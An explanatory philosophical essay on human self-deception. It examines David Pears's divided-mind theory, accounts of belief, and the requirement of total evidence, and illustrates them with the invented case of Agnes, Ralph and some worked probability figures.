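# Ascribing beliefs to subsystems that lack access to an agent's total evidence

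## What would it mean for part of a mind to believe something?

Philosophers have found self-deception hard to describe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* (2006) starts from a minimal description in which, because of some motive or emotion, a person seems to acquire and keep a false belief despite evidence to the contrary, and may behave as though she had some awareness of the truth. Some explanations divide the mind into a part that holds the unwelcome truth and a part that holds the comforting falsehood, and say that information does not pass freely between them. These explanations assume that part of a mind can believe something. Whether it can depends on what a belief is, and on how much of the person's knowledge that part can use.

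In an invented case, Agnes has been married to Ralph for twenty years. In the last few months he has begun working late on Thursdays, the phone bill shows a number she doesn't recognise, and a friend has told her about seeing him with a woman at a restaurant across town. When asked whether Ralph is faithful, Agnes says yes and means it. But she no longer shops in that part of town, takes the long way home on Thursdays, and changes the subject when the friend mentions the restaurant. Affairs are a stock example in this literature. *Real self-deception* (Mele 1997) lists them alongside children's drug use and serious illness, and the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses a similar case about Edna and her husband, Ed.

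It is natural to say that part of Agnes knows. Her words fit the belief that Ralph is faithful, but her driving fits the opposite belief, since a wife with no inkling of an affair would not know which neighbourhood to avoid. Van Fraassen (1985) observed that in the clearest cases of self-deception, we must be able to tell the person "You really knew all along". He allowed a weaker alternative, that she would have had to acknowledge the truth if she had faced the question honestly. The difference matters because someone who would have worked something out on reflection may not have believed it beforehand.

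Agnes's apparent avoidance also sets her apart from people who have merely failed to draw the right conclusion from their evidence. In *Incoherence and Irrationality*, the philosopher Donald Davidson recalled once walking into his neighbour's house by mistake. He accepted a drink from his neighbour's wife, thought someone had moved the furniture, and explained away one oddity after another until he saw that the room was a mirror image of his own living room. He had not been avoiding the idea that he was in the wrong house, because it had not occurred to him.

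But Agnes may only be fending off a suspicion. Mele argues that a wish can skew how people handle evidence even if they never believed the unwelcome thing. If that is all that happens in Agnes, no part of her believes there is an affair. Her detours alone can't settle this, because she might take the same route home whether she was only worried about an affair or privately knew of one.

### The two paradoxes

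A dishonest car dealer believes that a car is a wreck and intentionally gets the buyer to believe that it is sound. If self-deception is modelled on this kind of ordinary deception, Agnes must play both roles, and two paradoxes follow.

The static paradox concerns Agnes's state of mind at a single moment. As deceiver she believes Ralph is having an affair, and as deceived she believes he isn't. Some philosophers hold that the nature of belief rules out believing both at once. Griffioen (2010) adds in *The irrational project* that the comparison with ordinary deception seems to imply that Agnes is at least minimally aware of the contradiction, which is worse.

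Much of the air of impossibility comes from running together three descriptions. Let p stand for "Ralph is having an affair".

- Agnes believes p, and Agnes does not believe p.
- Agnes believes p, and Agnes believes not-p.
- Agnes believes (p and not-p).

The claim that Agnes both believes p and does not believe p contradicts itself, so no theory of the mind can make it true. Mele (2000), in *Self-Deception Unmasked*, points out that a strict analogy between self-deception and ordinary deception would lead to this claim, because a dealer who deceives a buyer lacks the belief he gives the buyer. It is consistent to say that Agnes believes p and also believes not-p, because then only her beliefs contradict each other, and people do contradict themselves. Davidson thought that nothing a person could say or do would be good enough grounds for ascribing to her an obviously contradictory belief,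 such as the belief that p and not-p. But he held that someone can believe each of two statements without believing their conjunction, and that self-deceivers do this.

People can hold inconsistent beliefs innocently. The philosopher David Lewis reported that he had once believed that the railway in Princeton ran roughly north–south, that Nassau Street ran roughly east–west, and that the two were roughly parallel. Egan (2021), in *Fragmented Models of Belief*, imagines how Lewis would have acted on these beliefs. On the train he would point along the tracks to show which way was north, on the street he would point across it, and to get from one to the other he would set off at a right angle. The beliefs stayed apart because he didn't use all three at once, not because he wished to separate them. So the state that is impossible according to the static paradox looks possible, but we still need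 to explain how Agnes keeps her two beliefs apart when she has so many occasions to compare them.

The dynamic paradox concerns how a person comes to deceive herself. Suppose Agnes takes the long way home so that she can go on believing Ralph is faithful. If she knows that this is her reason, she also knows that her confidence depends on not having looked, and she should lose that confidence. If she doesn't know her reason, it is hard to see in what sense she is carrying out a plan. Mele traces the puzzle to the assumption that deceiving is always intentional, together with the common view that people do knowingly whatever they do intentionally. He rejects the assumption. Those who keep it usually divide Agnes into a part that carries out the deception and a part that is deceived, as in David Pears's theory.

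### Three accounts of belief

*Belief* (Mandelbaum and Ballarini 2025) describes belief as the attitude we have when we regard something as true. Few would dispute that, but people disagree about what having the attitude consists in, and what "part of Agnes believes it" could mean depends on the answer.

Representationalists take a belief to be a stored representation with a certain causal role. In *The Nature of Belief From a Philosophical Perspective* (2022), Eric Schwitzgebel calls this view probably the dominant one, though he rejects it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) illustrates it with Kai, who reads that garden snails are hermaphrodites. Kai stores a representation of that fact, which goes unused for days until a video about molluscs brings it to mind. To be a belief, the representation must also be ready for use in relevant inferences and in working out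 how to get what one wants. A representation of Ralph's affair would therefore be a belief held by a part of Agnes if processes within that part used it in this way, for example by combining it with the fact that today is Thursday and turning the car. A trace of the friend's remark that was not available for such use wouldn't be a belief.

On Fred Dretske's representationalist view, a part of a mind would have to do a fair amount by itself to believe something. He held that an organism represents something when it contains a subsystem whose function is to enter a given state only if that thing is so. Certain marine bacteria, for example, have internal magnets that, in the northern hemisphere, guide them down towards deeper water, away from the oxygen that is toxic to them. Dretske accepted that these bacteria represent in a limited sense, but denied that they have beliefs in the full sense.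 In his view, belief requires an integrated set of such systems, which the organism has acquired partly through learning and which stand ready to guide behaviour. An isolated infidelity detector inside Agnes would fall well short of this, although Dretske regarded the exact cut-off as a matter of terminology.

Dispositionalists treat the inner machinery as incidental to belief. In *Dispositionalism vs. Representationalism* (2022), Schwitzgebel describes his own view that to believe there is beer in the fridge is to be disposed to act and react as such a believer characteristically does, such as by going to the fridge when one wants a beer and being surprised to find none. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the point with an alien called Rudolfo, who steps out of a spacecraft and becomes a tax lawyer and football fan. It seems natural to say he believes that a field goal is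 worth three points, even if nobody knows what goes on inside him. By the same reasoning, finding a stored sentence about the affair somewhere in Agnes's brain would not by itself show that anyone believes it. The dispositions in her case also belong to Agnes herself, since she takes the detour and she would or wouldn't be surprised by a confession. "A belief held by a part" could mean little more here than a cluster of her dispositions that show when she drives but not when she talks. Some philosophers with this outlook, including Schwitzgebel, would say that a person like Agnes is somewhere in between believing and not believing.

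Interpretationists hold that a system believes whatever the best interpretation of its behaviour ascribes to it. For Daniel Dennett, a system believes p if treating it as a rational agent with that belief captures, fairly simply, a pattern in its behaviour that one would miss by looking only at its physics or its design. If a woman boards up her windows, makes certain phone calls and stocks up on provisions, ascribing to her the belief that a hurricane may be coming reveals the pattern. This definition doesn't require the system to be a whole person, and Dennett accepts that a sufficiently sophisticated chess-playing machine would have beliefs. A part of Agnes would presumably count, then, if crediting it with its own beliefs and desires made her behaviour easier to predict than interpreting Agnes as a whole does. Davidson, the other leading interpretationist, set a stricter condition, that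 believers must produce behaviour an interpreter can read as language. The part of Agnes that avoids the restaurant produces none, since whenever she speaks on the subject, she says that Ralph is faithful. Both Dennett and Davidson also accepted that incompatible interpretations of someone may sometimes be equally good, with no further fact to decide between them. If Agnes is such a case, the question whether part of her believes in the affair may have no answer.

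### Subsystem, access and total evidence

A subsystem is a part of a mind or artificial network that has its own states and effects and shares only some information with the rest. If part of Agnes's mind registers the danger to her marriage and influences her driving but not her answers to questions, that part is a subsystem, whether or not it believes anything.

A part of a mind has access to information if it can use that information in its own inferences or to produce behaviour. It is not enough for the information to be somewhere in the same head. Egan gives the example of Lucille, who has seen *The Sound of Music*. Asked for the name of the youngest von Trapp child, she hesitates and says that she doesn't know. Asked whether the name was Gretl, she readily says yes. Both answers require the same information, but she can use it only when asked the second question. Another of Egan's examples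 is a friend from graduate school who was watching a film when a storm cut off the power to the house, and who went upstairs to check email on the computer instead, despite knowing that computers need electricity. Hardly anyone would say that a part of either person believed something that the person did not. Such patchy access is ordinary, and is not enough to make a part of Agnes a second believer.

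A believer's total evidence is all the relevant evidence they have. Under the requirement of total evidence, which Davidson takes from Carl Hempel and Rudolf Carnap, a believer choosing among mutually exclusive hypotheses should give most credence to the one that their total evidence supports best. Baghramian and Nicholson, in *The Puzzle of Self-Deception*, describe a self-deceptive belief as one that a person holds in breach of this rule. Agnes's evidence that Ralph is having an affair is the Thursdays, the phone number and the friend's report, and her evidence against it is his assurances and twenty good years. Suppose that her total evidence favours the affair. If she settles on his faithfulness by dwelling on the assurances, she breaks the rule.

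Davidson left open whether "available" evidence includes only the information someone has or also information she could get. Agnes could get a lot by driving down a certain street on a Thursday evening. If total evidence is limited to what she already has, as in the definition above, her detours do not themselves violate the requirement, though they keep her total evidence smaller than it could be.

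If a mind has parts, we also have to ask whose evidence is meant. Suppose a subsystem has access to Ralph's assurances but to no other relevant evidence. Given its evidence, it would be right to favour the view that he is faithful, while Agnes, who also has the phone bill, would be wrong to. Likewise, a subsystem that registered little more than the friend's report could be right to favour the view that he is having an affair. But it would lack nearly everything Agnes knows about Ralph, and some philosophers would doubt that anything so badly informed could have beliefs.

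### Where a belief is, and who has it

Someone who says "part of her knows" makes two claims. The first is that a belief is located in one part of her mind and not in another. The second is that the part with the belief is itself a believer.

A belief can be located in part of a mind without that part being a believer. Suppose that a neuroscientist found the patch of cortex that stores what Kai learned about snails. A representationalist could say that the belief is there, in a fairly literal sense, but that Kai is still the one who has it. Similarly, some subsystem of Agnes might contain a representation of the affair that functions enough like a belief to count as one. The right conclusion might then be that Agnes believes Ralph is unfaithful but has poor access to her own belief. An interpretationist might instead treat a subsystem as a believer, because doing so predicts what it will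 do, while denying that its beliefs are stored at particular places inside it. A strict dispositionalist will probably think it is a mistake to ask where a belief is located.

Which of the two claims a theory of self-deception needs depends on what it uses the part to explain. To answer the static paradox, it may be enough that two beliefs are isolated from each other, and Agnes herself can then hold both. A theory that answers the dynamic paradox by attributing the scheme to a part needs more. The part has to want Agnes to go on trusting Ralph, believe that the restaurant threatens that trust, and choose the detour for that reason. It is hard to see how something that is not a believer could do all this.

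## How did David Pears divide the mind, and which beliefs did he place in the subsystem?

In *Motivated Irrationality* (1984), the British philosopher David Pears proposed that part of a self-deceiver's mind acts as the deceiver. In his account, a small subsystem can form around a wish and then lead the rest of the person to believe what she wishes were true. Several philosophers have responded to the paradoxes of self-deception by dividing the person into parts, and Porcher, in *Can anosognosia vindicate traditionalism about self-deception?*, considers Pears's solution the most radical.

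Pears brought in the subsystem only for people who are competent to notice that they are being irrational, and to stop, but who carry on. He defined irrationality broadly, as the incorrect processing of information in the mind. Mele (1986), who reviewed the book in *Self-Deception and "Akrasia"*, describes how Pears arranged cases of irrationality on a spectrum. At the "cold" end, no wish plays any part. For example, a gambler who feels sure that heads is due after a run of tails has fallen into a bad habit of reasoning. At the "hot" end, where the central kinds of self-deception belong, a wish or desire causes the faulty processing.

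### A wish and the belief that would defeat it

Agnes wishes that Ralph were faithful. She can't make him faithful, but she can get much of the same comfort by believing that he is. So her wish leads to a wish to believe he is faithful, and that second wish produces the belief. Bak (1987), in *Philosophical Problems and Paradoxes in the Concept of Self-Deception*, calls this the Freudian short-circuit. Plain wishful thinking requires only these steps.

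But Agnes is a competent reasoner, and she can tell that, given what she knows, it would be irrational to believe that Ralph is faithful. Pears called this second thought the cautionary belief. It is a belief about another belief, and it differs from the belief that Ralph is having an affair, because Agnes could recognise that her evidence no longer supports trusting him without concluding that he is unfaithful. Griffioen explains the term a little more loosely than Pears does in the words Bak quotes, since she also counts the belief that a wish is causing the trust. Either belief would normally make Agnes reconsider.

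Pears argued that the wish can't simply stand between Agnes's evidence and her beliefs "like a policeman directing traffic", because people's beliefs adjust to their evidence directly. He thought that if we say there is a strategy here, we have to ascribe it to a subsystem. In a passage that both Bak and Porcher quote, he describes this subsystem as having the organisation of a person and being entirely rational from its own point of view. It wants the main system to form the irrational belief and is aware that this won't happen if the cautionary belief intervenes, so it stops the cautionary belief from intervening.

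The main system is the part that runs Agnes's daily life. According to Bak, it contains both the irrational belief and the information that makes the belief irrational. So Agnes's main system still has the evidence of the Thursdays, the phone number and the friend's report, and lacks only the cautionary belief. It could presumably form that belief again whenever she put the three together, so the subsystem has to keep hiding it. On Bak's reading, the subsystem exists only while there is something to conceal.

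Pears distinguished an irrational belief's productive cause, which generates it, from its permissive cause, which allows it to form. When a pan of milk boils over, the productive cause is the lit gas and the permissive cause is that nobody is watching the pan. In Agnes's case, the productive cause is her wish and the permissive cause is the absence of the cautionary belief from her consciousness. Pears allowed that bad habits of reasoning could also be productive causes, and Griffioen adds emotions such as fear and self-loathing. Her example is a jealous husband who keeps persuading himself that his wife is unfaithful, although he plainly doesn't want her to be.

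This arrangement lets Pears answer both paradoxes. Griffioen, who applies the theory to her own version of the Agnes and Ralph story, points out that Agnes's trust and the cautionary belief sit in separate systems, so their coexistence is no more paradoxical than a disagreement between two people. The answer to the dynamic paradox is that the plan belongs to the subsystem, so Agnes need not be aware of it while it is working.

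Pears had earlier given a simpler answer to the dynamic paradox, in a 1974 paper that Bak discusses. He pointed out that deceiving oneself takes time. Agnes might begin by openly deciding to dwell on Ralph's good points, because she suspects something and would rather not. Months later she might have forgotten why she began. She could hardly have planned for that stage in advance, so from then on she would have to rely on her wish to guide her. Pears thought that such projects are mostly improvised. In his 1984 theory, the subsystem improvises them.

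### Two ways to draw the boundary

To say which of Agnes's beliefs belong to the subsystem, Pears needed a criterion, and he discussed two.

The first is accessibility to consciousness. The main system includes everything accessible to the person's consciousness, and the subsystem includes whatever else we need to explain what she says and does. Pears took this idea from Freud. To apply it, we would first look at what Agnes can bring to mind. If that explained both her trust and her detours, we would have no reason to posit a subsystem.

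The meaning of "accessible" is unclear here. Freud called material that is out of mind preconscious if a person can bring it to mind fairly readily, and unconscious if she can't do so without great effort or outside help. Pears thought that self-deception often requires only a shallow suppression into the preconscious. But if "accessible" covers everything Agnes could bring to mind, then her preconscious cautionary belief is in the main system, and the subsystem has hidden nothing. Pears must have meant something narrower, such as what she can readily attend to at the time. This reading fits Bak's description of the preconscious as what the self-deceiver can attend to only with some effort.

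The other criterion, which Pears discusses as Davidson's, is functional. The proper function of a cautionary belief is to stop the irrational belief from forming. If it fails to do this, and is content, as Pears puts it, "to sit on the sideline and let it happen", it belongs to a subsystem for that reason alone, whether or not the person is conscious of it. Suppose Agnes consciously thinks that she is a fool to trust Ralph but goes on trusting him. Her cautionary belief is in the main system by the first criterion because it is conscious, but in a subsystem by the functional criterion because it failed to intervene.

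Pears complained that the functional criterion fits the facts too easily. Whenever a person is irrational in a way she could have avoided, some belief has failed to correct her, and so by definition her mind is divided. He thought this seemed to "deprive the theory of all explanatory power". Suppose a gambler knows that a coin has no memory but still feels sure that heads is due. The theory explains his error by placing his knowledge in a subsystem, but our only reason for placing it there is that it did not correct him.

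The complaint seems right, though Pears softened it by accepting that the functional theory was never meant to identify the permissive cause of irrationality. The theory describes how the irrational person's beliefs fail to interact, and leaves open what makes the failure possible. Pears also thought it compatible with Freud's idea, since function could describe the division and consciousness could explain it. Bak adds, in favour of consciousness, that we could at least discover empirically whether a belief is conscious. If we could find out whether Agnes was conscious of her cautionary belief without first asking whether it had stopped her, we could then ask whether being conscious of such a belief goes together with being stopped by it.

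Pears also noticed two versions of the functional criterion. One assigns a state to a subsystem because the state fails to affect the main system rationally, as Agnes's cautionary belief does. The other does so because the state affects the main system irrationally, as her wish does. Bak reports that Pears preferred the first, and that Davidson had told Pears in conversation that he did too. If irrational influence were enough, every irrationality would require a subsystem, including those the person had no means of detecting. But dividing a mind to keep two states apart is pointless if the person can't detect their conflict. Creative thinking would also require many subsystems, since it relies so much on non-rational associations.

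### Why does a hidden cautionary belief lose its power?

The accessibility criterion is useful to Pears only if consciousness affects what a cautionary belief can do. He took from Freud the principle that a conscious cautionary belief would prevent the irrational belief from forming, but one that is not conscious would not. He examined the two halves of this principle separately.

Pears was certain that a conscious cautionary belief does not always stop mild irrationality. For example, a mother may know that fondness colours her opinion of her son's paintings and still think them wonderful. He found it plausible, however, that a conscious cautionary belief always stops serious irrationality. Hiding the cautionary belief therefore makes mild irrationality easier but is not necessary for it.

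It is not clear which kind of case Agnes is. A run of late Thursdays, an unfamiliar number and a dinner across town could have innocent explanations, and she might be able to keep trusting Ralph without hiding anything from herself. The full theory applies to her only if her evidence is so strong that she could not consciously admit its strength and still trust him.

The other half of the principle raises a harder problem, which is why a cautionary belief should lose its effect when it drops out of consciousness. Preconscious beliefs often have their normal effects on what people do. Bak's example is Emma, a devout Catholic who has had a child outside marriage and has come to believe sincerely that she has no such child. She avoids a photograph album because she suspects, without being conscious of the suspicion, that it contains distressing pictures. In the same way, a belief about the restaurant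 that Agnes never brings to mind could guide her driving. If so, we need to know why the cautionary belief can't also undermine her trust without being conscious.

Pears answered that the wish blocks one belief and lets the other through. The belief about the restaurant helps to keep Agnes trusting, so a subsystem that wants her to go on trusting has good reason to let it affect her driving. The cautionary belief would end her trust, so the subsystem blocks it. This explains the difference between the two beliefs, which lack of consciousness alone could not explain. It also means that the cautionary belief is ineffective because of the wish, not because it dropped out of consciousness, so the productive cause explains much of what the permissive cause had seemed to explain.

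Pears did not say how a wish could block a belief. He had a similar difficulty explaining how the wish hides its own role, since Agnes would stop trusting Ralph if she noticed that she believed in him only because she wanted to. A second wish might hide the first, but something would then have to hide the second, and so on without end. In a 1982 paper that Bak quotes, Pears preferred to say that the wish suppresses awareness of itself, but he conceded that we may have no picture of how this works.

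### What each part of Agnes believes, wants and can access

Suppose that Agnes's evidence is strong enough for the theory to apply in full. Her mind then divides roughly as follows.

| | Main system | Subsystem |
|---|---|---|
| Believes | Ralph is faithful. He works late on Thursdays, there is a strange number on the phone bill, and a friend saw him with a woman. | It would be irrational, given all this, to believe that Ralph is faithful. The main system would stop trusting him if it noticed. |
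| Wants | To know the truth, and for Ralph to be faithful | The main system to go on believing that Ralph is faithful |
| Can access | The outside world and its own evidence | The main system's evidence, its difficulty with that evidence, and whether it still trusts Ralph |
| Cannot access | The cautionary belief and the subsystem's plan | The outside world, except through the main system |

The main system does not know what the subsystem believes or intends, but the subsystem has to know a good deal about the main system. According to Bak, the subsystem can succeed only if it reacts to what is in the main system, is aware that the evidence there points to an unwelcome conclusion, and is aware of when it has achieved its goal. A con artist has the same advantage over his victim, and needs it to know when to tell another reassuring story.

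Pears suggested that the subsystem's environment is the main system, whereas the main system's environment is the outside world. Agnes's main system hears the friend and reads the phone bill. The subsystem has no direct access to either, so anything it knows about Ralph must come through the main system.

The subsystem also seems to contain little. In the passages that Griffioen, Bak and Porcher quote, Pears describes a subsystem that forms around one wish and has one purpose. As he describes it, it needs the wish, the cautionary belief and some knowledge of the main system, and it is not clear that it needs anything else. Griffioen often writes as if the whole preconscious were deceiving Agnes, but the preconscious is larger than the subsystem Pears describes and would also include her dentist's name and what she had for lunch.

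His interpreters also differ over whether the subsystem believes that Ralph is having an affair. Griffioen thinks that it need not, while Bak's diagram places that belief in the subsystem alongside the cautionary one. Pears's own words support Griffioen, at least at first. He wrote that a subsystem built around the wish to form the irrational belief cannot accommodate the rational belief that Ralph is having an affair. He even doubted that it could hold both the evidence and the cautionary belief, because together they would push it so hard towards the rational conclusion, although he had introduced the subsystem to house the cautionary belief.

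Pears had two ways out of this difficulty. One was to say that a system can react to a belief in another system without sharing it. If my neighbour thinks it is going to rain, I can expect her to take her washing in, even if I don't think it will rain. Agnes's subsystem could take account of the main system's belief about the phone bill without believing anything about the bill itself. But it would still have to represent the fact that the main system has this evidence, and that fact is itself fairly good evidence of an affair. If a rational subsystem knew that Agnes remembered her friend's report, and had no reason to doubt her memory, it could work out what the report suggested about Ralph.

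The other way out was to describe the wish differently. Perhaps the subsystem wishes the main system, rather than itself, to believe that Ralph is faithful, and so to be spared distress. A subsystem with that wish could hold the cautionary belief, the evidence and even the belief that Ralph is having an affair without conflict, just as a doctor can know that a patient is dying and want him not to know. With the wish described this way, Bak's diagram is possible too.

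But it is odd for a part of Agnes to have a wish on someone else's behalf. Porcher quotes the philosopher Tamar Gendler, who asks why a part that believed the painful truth, and was bothered by it, would gain anything from getting someone else to believe the opposite. The part might be acting out of concern for the main system, and Pears's description of the new wish sounds somewhat altruistic. Griffioen doubts that this motive fits every case. She imagines a man at a party who convinces himself that he can safely have one more drink before driving home. The part of him that arranges this belief seems unlikely to be acting out of concern for his welfare.

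### The first reviews

Early reviewers admired *Motivated Irrationality*, with some reservations. Mele wrote that it advanced the understanding of self-deception and of action against one's better judgment. The political theorist Jon Elster, reviewing it in the *Times Literary Supplement*, thought it was bound to be controversial but praised it as outstandingly lucid and as the first comprehensive and unified treatment of its subject. The blurb for the 1999 reissue came from his review.

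In *When three is one*, Seabright judged Pears's reply to Jean-Paul Sartre a deft rebuttal. Sartre had objected that if a mental censor keeps a painful belief out of consciousness, the censor must itself know the belief in order to hide it, and so must be deceiving itself. Pears replied that the censor only has to keep the belief out of the main system. It could be aware of the belief, and might even share it. Seabright was less happy with the sharp line Pears drew between irrationality, which is faulty processing, and mere failures of perception or memory. Pears did not defend the line, and he admitted that wishes can influence what people forget. If Agnes's wish made her forget what her friend had told her, the forgetting would serve the same purpose as hiding the cautionary belief, but by Pears's definition it would apparently be a lapse of memory, not irrationality.

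### An agent without a separate consciousness

The reply to Sartre left open whether the subsystem is conscious. In *Motivated Irrationality*, Pears considered whether it might have its own internal consciousness. Bak points out that such a consciousness would be cut off from the outside world, and that we could never establish whether it existed. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics and Self-Deception* describes Pears as willing at times to attribute agency to the subsystem, at least in some incipient form.

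Pears took a clearer position in a 1991 paper, *Self-Deceptive Belief-Formation*, which Griffioen quotes at length. He described his explanation as "not homuncular but anthropoid". A homunculus would be a little man inside the person, with all the features of a human agent on a smaller scale. Pears's subsystem has only some of those features, but has them at full scale. It processes information as effectively as conscious thought does, and he considered this enough to make it a separate centre of agency, though not a separate centre of consciousness.

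Pears thought that we can tell from behaviour that the subsystem knows what it is doing and why, and that it is aware of its own success. In Agnes's case the behaviour would be her detours and changes of subject, but these are weak evidence of a part that knows its own reasons, since worry alone could also produce them. The subsystem also lacks some things we expect of someone who acts intentionally. It can't avow its intention at the time, and no one can describe in detail the basic actions by which it carries the intention out. Griffioen argues that an agent who acts for reasons must be able to reflect on them, and that this ability would make the subsystem a homunculus after all.

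By 1991 Pears also required less ignorance of the person. Agnes may at times be aware of her wish or of the cautionary belief, as long as she fails to recognise or avow the intention to deceive herself while the subsystem is carrying it out. This weaker condition allows for people who have flashes of doubt. When the friend mentions the restaurant again, for example, the cautionary belief comes to Agnes's mind for a moment but is gone by the time she has changed the subject.

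Pears could give only a general description of how the subsystem brings this about. He wrote that it continuously influences the main system's thinking, but that we don't know how, because the task is so unlike the ordinary things people do intentionally. We could list the steps Agnes would take if she intended to ring the number on the phone bill, from finding the bill to pressing the keys, but no one can list the steps for keeping her from adding up the Thursdays.

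## Does lacking the agent's total evidence stop a part from having beliefs?

In Pears's theory, each part of Agnes lacks something that the other part has. The main system can't use the cautionary belief, and the subsystem learns about the outside world only through the main system. This suggests a short argument that a walled-off part can't believe anything:

1. A belief must answer to its believer's total evidence.
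2. A walled-off part of Agnes cannot consult Agnes's total evidence.
3. So the states of a walled-off part are not beliefs.

The first premise is appealing because responding to evidence is much of what separates beliefs from wishes and daydreams. But it concerns the evidence of whoever has the belief, while the second premise concerns Agnes's evidence, so the conclusion follows only if Agnes's evidence is what counts. Someone who thinks the part is a believer will reply that its beliefs need only answer to its own evidence. The phrase "answer to" is also ambiguous, since it could mean that a belief ought to fit the evidence, that it does fit, or that it could change if the evidence went against it.

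### What the requirement of total evidence demands

Under Carnap's 1950 version of the requirement, anyone who uses inductive logic in a real situation must base the degree of confirmation of a hypothesis on all the evidence available to them. Hempel (1962), in *Deductive Nomological vs. Statistical Explanation*, shows why we need a rule like this. Someone draws a ticket to pick one of a thousand urns, and then draws a ball from that urn. In urn 1 the chance of drawing a white ball is 99 in 100, and the other 999 urns hold only black balls. The ticket drawn is number 1. The probability of a white ball is about one in a thousand relative to the procedure as a whole, but 99 in 100 relative to the fact that the ball comes from urn 1. Both calculations are correct, but anyone who has seen the ticket must rely on the second, because the requirement obliges them to take the ticket into account.

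Hempel let people leave out evidence that makes no difference to the hypothesis, so Agnes can ignore the price of petrol. He also pointed out that the requirement is a maxim for applying inductive logic, not a principle of that logic, which covers only how strongly some statements support others. He thought people must follow the maxim to form beliefs rationally.

Neither Carnap nor Hempel used the requirement to decide who counts as a believer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap*, the relevant evidence is what is available to a scientist or to her scientific community. Schurz (2025), in *The requirement of total evidence*, refers to the evidence available to "the epistemic subject". If the subject can be as large as a community, the wording leaves open whether it can also be as small as a part of Agnes.

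### Good's argument for using everything

The philosopher A. J. Ayer asked in 1957 why anyone should prefer a probability based on more evidence. Suppose we are thinking of betting on a horse called Eclipse. We can work out its chances of winning given only that the champion jockey will ride it, or given everything we know about the race. If a probability is just a relation between a hypothesis and some evidence, as Carnap held, each figure is correct given the evidence used to calculate it.

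The statistician I. J. Good answered Ayer in a three-page note of 1967, which Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, reconstructs. Frank Ramsey and Janina Hosiasson had found similar arguments decades earlier. Good considered someone who has to choose an act and who could first make an observation that costs nothing. Let u(i, j) be the value of act j if hypothesis i is true. For each act j and each possible result k of the observation, define

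f(j, k) = Σᵢ P(Hᵢ) × P(Eₖ | Hᵢ) × u(i, j)

This is the amount that act j contributes to her expected utility from the cases in which she would see result k. If she doesn't look, she has to choose one act for all the cases, and the best she can expect is maxⱼ Σₖ f(j, k). If she looks first, she can choose the best act for each result, and can expect Σₖ maxⱼ f(j, k). The second figure can't be lower than the first, because she could look and then do what she would have done anyway. It is higher whenever no single act is best for every result.

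Schurz illustrates the theorem with an umbrella. The chance of rain is 20%, but it is 95% if the barometer has fallen and 15% if it hasn't. Taking the umbrella is worth 3 if it rains and −1 if it stays dry, and leaving it at home is worth 0. Without the barometer, taking the umbrella has an expected value of −0.2, so we should leave it at home. If we check the barometer, we can take the umbrella only when the reading has fallen, and taking it then has an expected value of 2.8. The reading falls about one day in sixteen, so checking is worth 0.175 on average.

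Good's theorem is about gathering new evidence, whereas Carnap's requirement is about evidence people already have. Graves (1989) treats these as separate problems. Good replied that we can treat our existing evidence as a record, and consulting the record as another observation. As long as consulting it takes almost no effort, we should continue until we have used all the evidence.

Neither part of Agnes's mind is in that position. The walled-off part can't consult the rest of the record, so Good's argument gives it no reason to do so. Agnes can consult more of it, but doing so would hurt. If she weighs the pain of finding out against the benefits, the theorem no longer guarantees that she does better by looking, and her detours could even be a sensible way to protect her happiness. They would still make her beliefs less accurate. Schurz points out that the theorem also covers predictions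 that we score only for their success, and by that standard Agnes does worse by ignoring what she knows.

The theorem also assumes that people have exact probabilities, and Agnes probably doesn't have one for Ralph's fidelity. *Can free evidence be bad?* argues that Good's result does not extend to agents with imprecise beliefs, at least on the plausible existing theories of how such agents should choose. Even where the theorem holds, it shows only that a believer does well to use all her evidence, not that someone who fails to do so has no beliefs.

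### A rule that believers can break

Taken as a rule, the requirement does not support the argument from missing evidence, because a belief that breaks the rule is irrational but still a belief. Baghramian and Nicholson's description of self-deception depends on this, since they say that the self-deceiver has a belief that breaks the rule.

Treating the requirement as a condition for belief would also leave people with very few beliefs. Suppes (1966), in *Probabilistic Inference and the Concept of Total Evidence*, observed that we forecast the weather without listing our evidence, and that the unconscious estimates we make when climbing stairs or catching a ball don't seem to use all the available evidence either. He thought so many kinds of exceptions cast doubt on the requirement even as an ideal. Schurz defends it as an ideal, but he too thinks people estimate the chance of rain from a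 few relevant facts they retrieve from memory. Under the requirement, they should retrieve the rest, which would be pointless advice if they had no opinion about the rain until they had done so.

Philosophers disagree about whether the requirement of total evidence is right even for ideal reasoners. Peter Fisher Epstein devised several cases in which he thinks it leads to mistaken conclusions, and Barrett and Sober reply in *The Requirement of Total Evidence* (2020) that his analysis of the most interesting one is flawed. Neither position implies that a creature with only some of the evidence has no beliefs.

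### Agnes in numbers

The following figures are invented. Suppose that, given the twenty years of marriage, the late Thursdays and the phone bill, the probability that Ralph is having an affair is 0.2. Three more pieces of evidence then come in. Agnes finds lipstick on one of his shirts, which is 6 times as likely if there is an affair as if there isn't. Her friend reports seeing him at the restaurant, which is 10 times as likely if there is an affair. Ralph assures her that nothing is going on, which is only a third as likely if there is. Suppose also that the three are independent of one another, both if there is an affair and if there isn't. We can then multiply the starting odds of 1 to 4 by whichever of these ratios apply.

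| Evidence added to the starting point | Odds of an affair | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 4 | 0.20 |
| Lipstick, friend's report and reassurance | 5 to 1 | 0.83 |
| Lipstick and friend's report only | 15 to 1 | 0.94 |
| Reassurance only | 1 to 12 | 0.08 |

Agnes's evidence can be divided between two parts of her. The part that guides her driving has the lipstick and the friend's report, and the part that talks has only the reassurance. This division is sharper than Pears's, which left the unwelcome evidence in the main system and hid only the cautionary belief. The driving part is right to be 94% confident that there is an affair, and the talking part is right to be 92% confident that there isn't. Hempel noted that one consistent body of evidence can't make both a hypothesis and its negation highly probable, because the two probabilities must add up to one. That limit doesn't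 rule out this case, because each part has its own body of evidence.

So each part can satisfy the requirement while Agnes does not. Her total evidence supports a confidence of 0.83, and neither part has that confidence. The gloomy part lacks the reassurance and is therefore too sure, so it isn't simply the part that knows the truth. If Agnes should move out only when the probability of an affair is above 0.9, the gloomy part's confidence would support moving out, but her total evidence would not.

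A part can rationally rely on one-sided evidence only if it has no idea that the evidence is one-sided. Hempel thought it irrational to rely on evidence that one knows to be selectively biased. If the driving part could tell that it received only bad news about Ralph, it should lower its confidence, even without knowing what the good news was. The same would apply to Pears's subsystem, since it has to know a good deal about what the main system thinks.

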